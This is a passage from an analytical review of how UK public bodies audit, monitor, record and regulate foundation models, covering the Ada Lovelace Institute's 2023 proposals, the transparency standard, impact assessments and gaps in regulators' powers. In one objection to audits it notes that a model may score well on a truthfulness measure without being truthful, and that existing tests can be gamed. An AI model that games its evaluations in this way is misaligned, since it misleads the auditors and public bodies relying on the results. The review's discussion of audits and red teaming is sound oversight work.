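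The institute is less clear about how firmly it recommends compulsory audits. The body of the review calls them "a possible oversight mechanism", but the conclusion lists them among its priorities. The briefing includes them among steps policymakers "could take". The institute evidently favoured compulsory audits but had not settled how they would work.

### Five objections

Jones concedes that even a good audit can miss risks. Auditors have to turn ideas such as truthfulness into something they can measure, and a model may score well on the measure without being truthful in practice. The institute's later report *Under the radar?* strengthens this objection. According to UKAuthority, it found that developers could game existing tests and that laboratory tests can't establish a product's safety on their own. These limits are a reason to keep monitoring systems after an audit, and to distrust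 any certificate that states only that a model is safe.

Auditors also can't settle political choices. Jones imagines a new system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly flags fewer people overall but changes which groups they belong to. To use invented numbers, total wrongful flags might fall from 1,000 to 600 while those against disabled claimants rise from 200 to 300. An auditor can report both changes but can't decide whether the first justifies the second. Jones would put such questions to the public through organised deliberation.

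Audits take companies time and money. Jones replies that they also prevent accidents and protect reputations, which may persuade a large developer more than a start-up that can't afford the fee. AI audits could run into the same problems as cybersecurity certification. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which certification under one international cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the price. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) says long forms and complex requirements already keep young companies out of public contracts. Government could pay for small suppliers' audits, but the review doesn't propose this.

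Ensuring that auditors do good work is harder. Jones wants government to certify auditors or approve audits case by case, and suggests creating a board to oversee auditors. Without clear standards, auditors may end up advising the companies they are supposed to examine. Two years later, the UK government still found the quality of assurance services unclear, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, was issuing AI assurance certificates. A legal duty introduced then would have forced public bodies to buy audits whose quality they couldn't judge.

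Jones answers the concern about delay by saying that waiting can be worthwhile if it gives officials time to deal with risks. As a compromise, Jones suggests that government could require audits only for live systems that many staff or members of the public use regularly. Prototypes and limited pilots would be exempt if they had their own thorough risk assessment, a defined scope and an end date.

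The exemption makes sense for a small trial of a system that writes meeting notes. But whether a system is exempt depends on how many people use it and what stage it has reached, and a small pilot can still do serious harm. The Home Office's asylum pilot, for instance, might have qualified. A better rule would also depend on what happens to a person when the system is wrong.

### Whether any audit is now compulsory

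No general UK rule requires a public body to have a foundation model independently audited before using it, but some narrower checks exist. The assessment that Assist passed before going live covered the service, not the company behind its model. Developers of an LLM for medical use must have evidence that it is safe, because it will probably count as a medical device.

The UK government has tried to improve the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. In the 2025 roadmap, it promised an £11 million fund for new testing methods and a group to prepare for an AI assurance profession. The group began an initial year of work in June 2026, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. It will write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills practitioners need and identify what information they should be able to see. The Ada Lovelace Institute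 is a founding member.

This order of work is defensible because the government was unsure how good existing auditors were. But companies can win public contracts without an audit, which removes the financial incentive on which the 2023 proposal relied. It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the new arrangements were working. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports the institute's warning that government lacks ways to measure whether AI oversight is effective.

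Independent testing of the most advanced models is voluntary too. The AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023, examines some of them before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its work also concentrates on security risks, so a council couldn't use a good result to judge whether a model gives reliable advice about housing benefit.

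In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In 2023 the institute had relied on public contracts to get companies to accept audits. A developer can avoid such an audit by giving up the contract, but it couldn't so easily refuse a regulator with legal powers.

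Two parliamentary committees have since identified related problems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of independent checks of safety claims and of legal powers of access to models. Until the law changes, a public body that wants an audit must negotiate one in its contract, and a council buying a standard office assistant may lack the bargaining power to get one.

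## Overseeing a system in use

After a public body launches a system, the supplier may update the model, and the rules the system explains may change. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore asks public bodies to keep checking a system for as long as they use it, train the staff who supervise it, publish what it does and give the public a say.

### Monitoring

Jones describes monitoring as a continuation of the audit that adds data and feedback from real use. Monitoring should also include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Officials from local and central government wanted public services to monitor both the systems they build and the ones they buy.

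The review gives little guidance on what to measure or how often. Suppose a council's benefits chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, and an update doubles that to 4%. Staff who check 100 random answers a month would expect two errors before the update and four after it. But even if nothing had changed, four or more errors would turn up by chance in about one month in seven. With 1,000 answers, staff would expect 20 errors before and 40 after, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. But they would have to read all 1,000 answers, and their time is part of the cost of the system.

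User feedback is cheaper but can miss the worst errors. A resident whom the chatbot wrongly turns away may never learn that the answer was wrong, and so may never complain. Jones also warns that a model can give outdated answers because its training data stops at a certain date. An extra check therefore makes sense just after the benefit rules change.

The institute's later work is more specific. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article introducing the institute's briefing of the same name, recommends tracking error rates, service quality, user satisfaction and equity of access, and running studies for longer.

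In the institute's study of transcription tools in social work, social workers differed a lot in how long they spent checking transcripts, and some managers implied that they might use any time saved to increase caseloads. Social workers with more cases would have less time to check each transcript, so errors could rise after the pilot, while a manager who counted only completed cases would see an improvement.

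Parker points out that some studies ask staff to estimate how much time AI saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. According to Markson, the briefing also warns that new tools are automating the civil service's current methods of estimating productivity. Automating a faulty method will produce more faulty estimates.

The 2023 review doesn't say whom a public body should tell when monitoring reveals a serious failure. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, proposes mandatory incident reporting. It also proposes sunset clauses for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, so that permission to use them would expire unless renewed. This would shift the burden of proof from critics who want a system stopped to the department that wants to keep it. But a service may depend on the system by the time permission expires,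 which would make renewal hard to refuse.

Small councils may struggle to do any of this alone. At a meeting on generative AI in local government, their representatives asked for a shared collection of use cases and a shared place to run experiments. The collection would be most useful if councils also included their failures.

### Training the supervisors

Some roundtable participants said that government's data scientists and product teams understood foundation models, but that the people overseeing them often didn't. They meant senior managers and officers in legal, commercial, data protection and compliance teams, who sign the contract, approve the risk assessment and can stop the project. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, for example, will ask the supplier the wrong questions.

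Jones recommends continuous training for everyone who develops, supervises or uses these systems, including staff at private companies that provide public services. Hiring experts is harder. Participants said government couldn't match private salaries, even after large technology companies had cut jobs. Jones suggests using an existing secondment programme to borrow specialists from those companies. This could work, but a specialist whose employer also sells models to government would have a conflict of interest.

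Training is a limited safeguard. Someone who understands automation bias may still accept a plausible summary at the end of a long day, so a department also has to give staff enough time to check the system's output.

### Published records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the government's template for telling the public about an algorithmic tool. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short explanation, for general readers, of what the tool does and why the body uses it. Tier 2 has the details:

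- who is responsible for the tool, including any supplier
- how staff use its output in a decision, what training they need and how people can appeal
- what data and models it uses
- its risks, what the body has done about them and any impact assessments.

Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* also lists performance and fairness assessments among the things a record should describe.

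In 2023 the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary. Jones wanted the whole public sector to use it, so that outsiders could examine individual systems and everyone could see how widely government used foundation models. Ideally, public bodies would also publish their audits in Tier 2 of the standard.

The government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, covers all departments, plus arm's-length bodies (public agencies that operate at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The requirement applied first to sixteen ministerial departments and HMRC.

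The requirement to publish records of algorithmic tools is government policy, not a statutory duty, and it is fairly weak. According to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), each organisation has to identify its own tools, so an outsider can't easily tell when a record is missing. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, bodies must publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one.

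A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it deals with the public directly. The requirement starts at the pilot stage. These examples come from the scope and exemptions policy:

| Type of tool | Needs a record | Doesn't need a record |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Summarises what the public submitted, for officials who will take decisions | Summarises meetings for individual civil servants, as Copilot does |
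| Chatbot | Answers the public's questions on a website | Answers staff questions about IT |
| Text recognition | Digitises application forms | Digitises handwritten documents for an archive |
| Statistical model | Scores people's priority for a service | Estimates total demand for a service |

By these tests GOV.UK Chat needs a record, and the Home Office's asylum summarising tool apparently needed one during its pilot. But everyday use of Copilot mostly doesn't need one. The records therefore can't give the complete account of foundation models in government that Jones wanted, even if every department complies.

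The police don't have to publish records. DSIT's *Response* to an information request lists only two from police forces, one of them about West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. A mandatory record probably would not have helped with the same force's false claim about a football match, because a record describes a tool and its intended use, and that error came from a Copilot search.

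The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials imagine that someone has requested the complete record, then leave out whatever they could legally refuse to release. They should usually replace a sensitive detail with a broader description, and only rarely hide a tool's existence. Under the policy, officials should also avoid using commercial confidentiality too freely, and buyers should tell suppliers from the start what they expect. This approach is practical but has the same limits as the law it copies. The information regulator has already let the Home Office withhold further material about its asylum pilots, and a department could presumably leave similar material out of a record.

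Compliance began slowly. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The National Audit Office had counted 74 uses of AI in autumn 2023, though not all would need a record. The committee's count is almost two years old, so it is better evidence of the slow start than of the present total.

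The standard is still only recommended for councils and the rest of the public sector, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Some use it anyway. Data in Government gives the example of Camden Council's RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent so that the council can help them. Another record describes a tool that automatically issues energy bill rebates, so people don't have to apply. This is close to Jones's idea of using AI to reach people who miss out on benefits, although such a tool need not use a foundation model.

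### Choices for the public

A published record shows people what a department has already decided. Jones wants the public involved earlier, particularly when a decision depends on questions of value that technical tests can't settle.

The invented fraud detector wrongly flags fewer people overall but more disabled claimants. The department could keep its old system and wrongly investigate more people. It could adopt the new one and accept the extra burden on disabled claimants. Or it could require stronger evidence before flagging disabled claimants, and probably miss more fraud. Choosing between these means deciding how much unequal treatment, total hardship and lost money each matter. Equality law limits the options, since even a citizens' panel can't authorise unlawful discrimination.

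Jones gives other examples of political choices, such as whether a model should decide which information officials see first, and whether government should use AI to make services more targeted and means-tested. One way to consult people is a citizens' assembly, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Another is a participatory impact assessment, in which people help identify a system's likely effects.

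Opinion polls are a poor substitute. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a YouGov survey in which 87% of people backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The result shows strong support for regulation, but it wouldn't help a department decide what to do about its fraud detector.

Participation is especially difficult with foundation models because they have no fixed use. People can discuss a tool that drafts letters about rent arrears because they can imagine receiving one, but they will find it much harder to judge a model that might draft those letters, screen job applicants or summarise medical notes, depending on who uses it. Earlier research by the institute found that commercial AI labs didn't consult the public regularly and had no common way of doing so. Jones acknowledges that how public bodies should consult people also remains unclear.

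Public bodies could consult people about each application instead of the underlying model. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that government authorise a system for specified uses and reassess it before anyone uses it for something else. This would make consultation easier, because a public body could consult people at each of those points. Consulting on every use wouldn't work for an office assistant, which staff use for many small tasks, but the public could at least help decide which tasks are off limits.

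The evidence that participation leads to better decisions is limited. Jones relies largely on the institute's own research, which found that participation can strengthen accountability and broaden the range of effects that people consider. The institute also runs participation exercises, so it isn't a neutral judge of them.

### Impact assessments and data protection law

Government participants regarded two existing documents as essential for managing the risks of any algorithmic system. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines the risks of using personal data, and the law requires one when those risks are high. An equality impact assessment examines how a policy or service affects groups such as disabled people or ethnic minorities. Public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality, but in England the law doesn't generally require them to write a formal assessment. Allison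 Gardner, a Labour MP, argues in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's paper that an equality impact assessment should be mandatory for every government AI system.

Both assessments cover a particular use, so they need updating when the use changes. If a council connects its benefits chatbot to residents' case files, the original DPIA no longer describes the risks.

In 2023 the government was trying to loosen these rules through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Jones objected that the bill would remove safeguards, including the duty to carry out DPIAs for high-risk uses, and asked the government to reconsider. This slightly overstated the change, because the bill would have replaced the DPIA with a simpler assessment. But the new assessment would have required less detail at a time when public bodies were starting to use systems that few of their lawyers understood.

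The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, kept the duty to carry out DPIAs, as the institute had wanted, but relaxed the rules on decisions that computers make without meaningful human involvement. Organisations could previously make significant decisions about people this way only in a few circumstances. They can now do so more freely if they tell people about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health records, which many disability benefit decisions involve.

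The definition of meaningful involvement matters because an official who approves every recommendation in a few seconds contributes very little. A department could look for this by monitoring how often staff disagree with the system. A very low rate might mean the system is excellent or nobody is checking it, so the department would also need to review some approved cases.

### What the legal survey found

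For the AI Law Consultancy's survey, Ameer Ismail, a barrister, first searched two legal databases for UK legislation that mentioned AI or newer terms such as "foundation model". Ismail then used 19 search terms to search the websites of public bodies that the consultancy and the institute had chosen in advance, and used Google when a website's own search worked badly. Robin Allen and Dee Masters, who run the consultancy, supervised the work and acknowledged that it might have missed some documents.

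No UK legislation mentioned foundation models, LLMs or related terms. The law did mention AI in a few specialised areas, including export controls dating back to 1985, but not in connection with public bodies' decisions about people. Existing law still applied to the models, because data protection and equality law apply whatever technology a body uses, and medical device rules can cover an LLM.

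The survey also found that 21 public bodies had given some consideration to foundation models or related ideas, while "nearly 40" had apparently said nothing about them publicly. Allen and Masters called this "alarming".

The second figure is unreliable. The printed list has 43 entries but names the General Medical Council twice, so it covers 42 bodies. One is NHS Improvement, which had already become part of NHS England, a body on the other list. Another is the Central Digital and Data Office, even though Jones credits it with the guidance for civil servants on generative AI, which was published two days after the survey began. The office belonged to the Cabinet Office, which is among the 21, so the researchers may have credited the guidance to the Cabinet Office instead.

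A body may have considered foundation models without saying anything about them publicly. The National Audit Office, for example, is listed as having made no public statement, but its chief analyst contributed to the institute's review. The survey is still decent evidence that many regulators, including those for schools, social care and social housing, had told the public nothing about foundation models by July 2023.

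Jones recommends that public bodies review their own policies and progress at least twice a year and publish the results. Allen and Masters had asked for a regular review of these organisations' work, but did not say who should carry it out. If a regulator had done nothing, an outside reviewer would be more likely than the regulator itself to point that out.

### Whether regulators have the powers they need

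A regulator has only the powers the law gives it. If it exceeds them, the organisation it regulates can ask a court to overturn its decision through judicial review. For example, if the social housing regulator ordered landlords to have their chatbots independently tested, a landlord could argue that Parliament had never given the regulator that power. If the court agreed, the order would fail. A cautious regulator might therefore do nothing, even if it knew the chatbots were giving tenants bad advice.

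Allen and Masters thought the risk was greatest for regulators without specific data functions. They suggested changing individual regulators' legal functions or amending the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006. The institute recommended that the government consider giving all regulators a common set of AI powers. It also asked ministers to explain how their AI principles would apply where no regulator was clearly responsible, as in much of the public sector.

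Regulators still have no such common powers. The 2025 Act strengthened the data protection regulator's ability to investigate, but did not do the same for the regulators of schools or housing. In her August 2026 foreword, Gardner says that the UK has no overarching law on AI and that the legislation her party promised in 2024 has not appeared.

The public sector's use of AI has grown considerably since then. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports more than 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth £3.35 billion, and calls for an oversight authority with enforcement powers, independent of government and industry. Jim Killock, director of Open Rights Group, says in the group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* that there are no "effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make these systems respect human rights. Public bodies must already obey human rights, equality and data protection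 law, so the dispute is over whether anyone enforces it effectively. A single authority would reduce uncertainty over who is responsible, though it would need experts in fields as different as policing and social care.

The institute's own recent work also suggests that the gaps remain. In 2026 it studied the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments. Their joint report found limited regulation or guidance for many possible uses of AI in the public sector, according to Latest Health News' *Care and consideration* (2026). NICE had hired the institute's parent foundation, without competition, for two months of work on NICE's use of AI, according to its contract notice. That arrangement probably gave the researchers good access, but one organisation's experience is weak evidence about the public sector as a whole.

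Some of the missing guidance is now appearing. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November, covers children's and adults' services in England. It is non-statutory, so a council that ignores it breaks the law only if it breaches an existing duty, such as the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment.
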